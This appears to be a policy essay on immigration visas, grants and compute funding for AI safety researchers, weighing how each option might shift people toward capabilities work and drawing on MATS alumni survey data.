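Guerra's visa would miss many newcomers to safety research. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, and 40 per cent of the alumni surveyed in 2024 had no degree above a bachelor's, according to *MATS alumni impact analysis*. Burke's visa requires money from American investors, and a nonprofit such as METR could not offer them a return.

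Burke's proposal would also weaken network effects, because founders would have to live in an Opportunity Zone, an economically distressed area that qualifies for tax breaks. Burke wants to spread the gains beyond places like San Francisco, though San Francisco and Oakland have had such zones too. Burke recommends that any cap on founders be at least 10,000 a year, but far fewer would probably qualify. That cap is about five times the number of AI companies that received their first funding in America in 2025.

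The J-1 change is the most directly useful to safety fellows, because MATS brings people to Berkeley on that visa. The two-year rule, which also applied to the Fulbright scholars, covers people whose skills appear on a list for their home country. In December 2024 the State Department removed China, India and many other countries from the list, which means much of this reform has already happened.

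None of these proposals distinguishes safety from capabilities. Since far more people work on capabilities, most of the extra researchers would too.

### Visas for safety researchers

American law already favours some safety researchers by accident. Because the H-1B cap exempts nonprofit research organisations, groups like METR and Redwood Research may be able to sponsor researchers for the visa at any time of year. They would also avoid the proposed fee of $103,265. If OpenAI later wanted to hire one of these researchers on an H-1B, it would usually have to enter the lottery.

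IFP considers this a defect because it keeps researchers in universities when they could be turning ideas into products. For someone who wants to slow capabilities but not safety research, it is one of the few advantages of the present system. But the exemption depends on the employer, not the work, so it helps a university professor who makes models more capable but not a safety researcher at Anthropic.

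A special visa for safety research would fix this, but could easily admit many capability researchers. Suppose 50 safety researchers and 950 capability researchers apply, and officials judge 90 per cent of each group correctly. They would approve 45 safety researchers and 95 capability researchers, so about two-thirds of the visas would go to capability researchers. Applicants would also learn to describe their work as safety research, which is easy when some work counts as both.

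Any fixed definition would also go out of date. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that research on understanding how models work fell from 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 per cent in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18 to 60 per cent. The 2020 percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 34 papers, so the size of the change is uncertain, but officials using a 2020 list would probably miss much of today's work. Classifying researchers by employer would be no better. The list of organisations that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) used when collecting safety papers included Anthropic, DeepMind, Google Research and Meta, all of which also build powerful models.

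American law ties some immigration benefits to a particular kind of work. Foreign doctors on J-1 visas can avoid having to return home for two years by working for three years where doctors are scarce. A similar rule could let safety researchers stay if they did safety work for three years. But officials would find it much harder to check that an engineer at OpenAI still works on safety than that a doctor works at a rural clinic. The engineer could move to a team that makes models more capable without changing her employer or job title, and once she had a green card, she could work on whatever she liked.

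Private funders can avoid the legal definition by judging each person's research themselves, although they might favour friends or fashionable topics. Open Philanthropy recommended a $900,000 grant to help more people use existing skilled visas, as part of its work on innovation in general. If lawyers charged $10,000 per application, the same money could pay for applications for 90 safety researchers, about 8 per cent of the estimated field in 2025.

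A fund for skilled migrants in general is harder to defend on safety grounds. *Talent Mobility Fund* (JKM, 2024) proposed one partly to secure the American lead over China. A reader objected that it could also speed up capabilities. JKM replied that OpenAI's plan for making AI safe used AI itself and needed talented people, so more immigration could help if companies like OpenAI took the risks seriously. Whether the money went to safety would then depend on the companies. A fund limited to safety researchers could partly avoid this problem.

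### Grants and computing power at home

Funders can also pay safety researchers to work where they already live, which would mostly help people who can't get an American visa or don't want to move. MATS offers London as a fallback for fellows who can't enter the United States, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. OpenAI's *Safety Fellowship* offers a stipend, computing resources and a mentor, and lets fellows work remotely. They don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so the programme can't replace a job there.

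*MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* lists a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical fellows. If a powerful chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that pays for about nine chips running day and night. A fellow could use them to study a small model in detail, but not to train anything close to the frontier.

Grant money is easier to misuse than a visa, because a researcher can use the same chips to run one experiment for the funder and another for a future start-up. Funders could ask for the code and records of each run. They could also measure whether the work makes models safer, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows that this is difficult. Across 41 models, the correlation between general ability and resistance to tricks that get round a model's safeguards was only 0.34 (1 would be a perfect match). In a group of 21 models it was 0.08, and other safety tests gave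 different patterns. Better safety scores therefore reflect more than general ability, but no single score can prove that a project is safety research.

If a grantee later joins a capability team, the funder has paid to train a capability researcher. This can happen even if the grantee never moves to the United States, since American companies have offices in London and Zurich.

### How often safety researchers change sides

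The best evidence on job changes comes from MATS. In its 2024 survey, 78 per cent of 72 respondents were working on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. One respondent (1.4 per cent) was working on capabilities, or three of 74 (4 per cent) counting two people who answered late.

These figures are probably too low. Only 46 per cent of former fellows responded, and those who had left safety had less reason to respond. If a tenth of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the true share would be about 6 per cent. Most respondents had finished the programme less than three years earlier, so the survey provides little evidence about whole careers. It also generally counted people on safety teams at AI companies as safety researchers, even if their work also improved products.

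Later figures are similar but less detailed. MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 work in alignment, transparency and security. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives about 80 per cent, and says around a tenth have helped to found AI safety start-ups. Some of the people who have left safety may be teaching or finishing a doctorate in another subject rather than working on a capability team.

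Suppose visas bring 100 safety researchers to the United States, and each would have done two-thirds as much safety work at home, as in the earlier invented example. If none of them would have quit safety work had they stayed home, the visas increase safety work as long as fewer than a third quit after moving. If 25 per cent quit after moving, the visas still add about 8 researchers' worth of safety work. If 25 per cent would also have quit at home, the visas add 25 researchers' worth.

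Averages can hide the moves that matter most, because one new company could do more for capabilities than hundreds of ordinary job changes. In 2021, people who had left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, founded Anthropic. In 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI, which had received money from funders worried about AI risk, to start Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate all work.

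Some people in the field don't see every such move as a loss. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues against safety work at the companies building the most advanced AI. A careers adviser replied that for some people a job at one of these companies, even outside safety, could be the best choice. Funders who agree with the adviser may want their grantees to make the moves that other funders are trying to prevent.

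A funder who wanted to keep grantees from moving into capabilities work could ask them to promise not to do such work for some years. In California that promise would probably be unenforceable, because the law that lets researchers move freely between rival laboratories also voids most agreements that stop people from doing lawful work.
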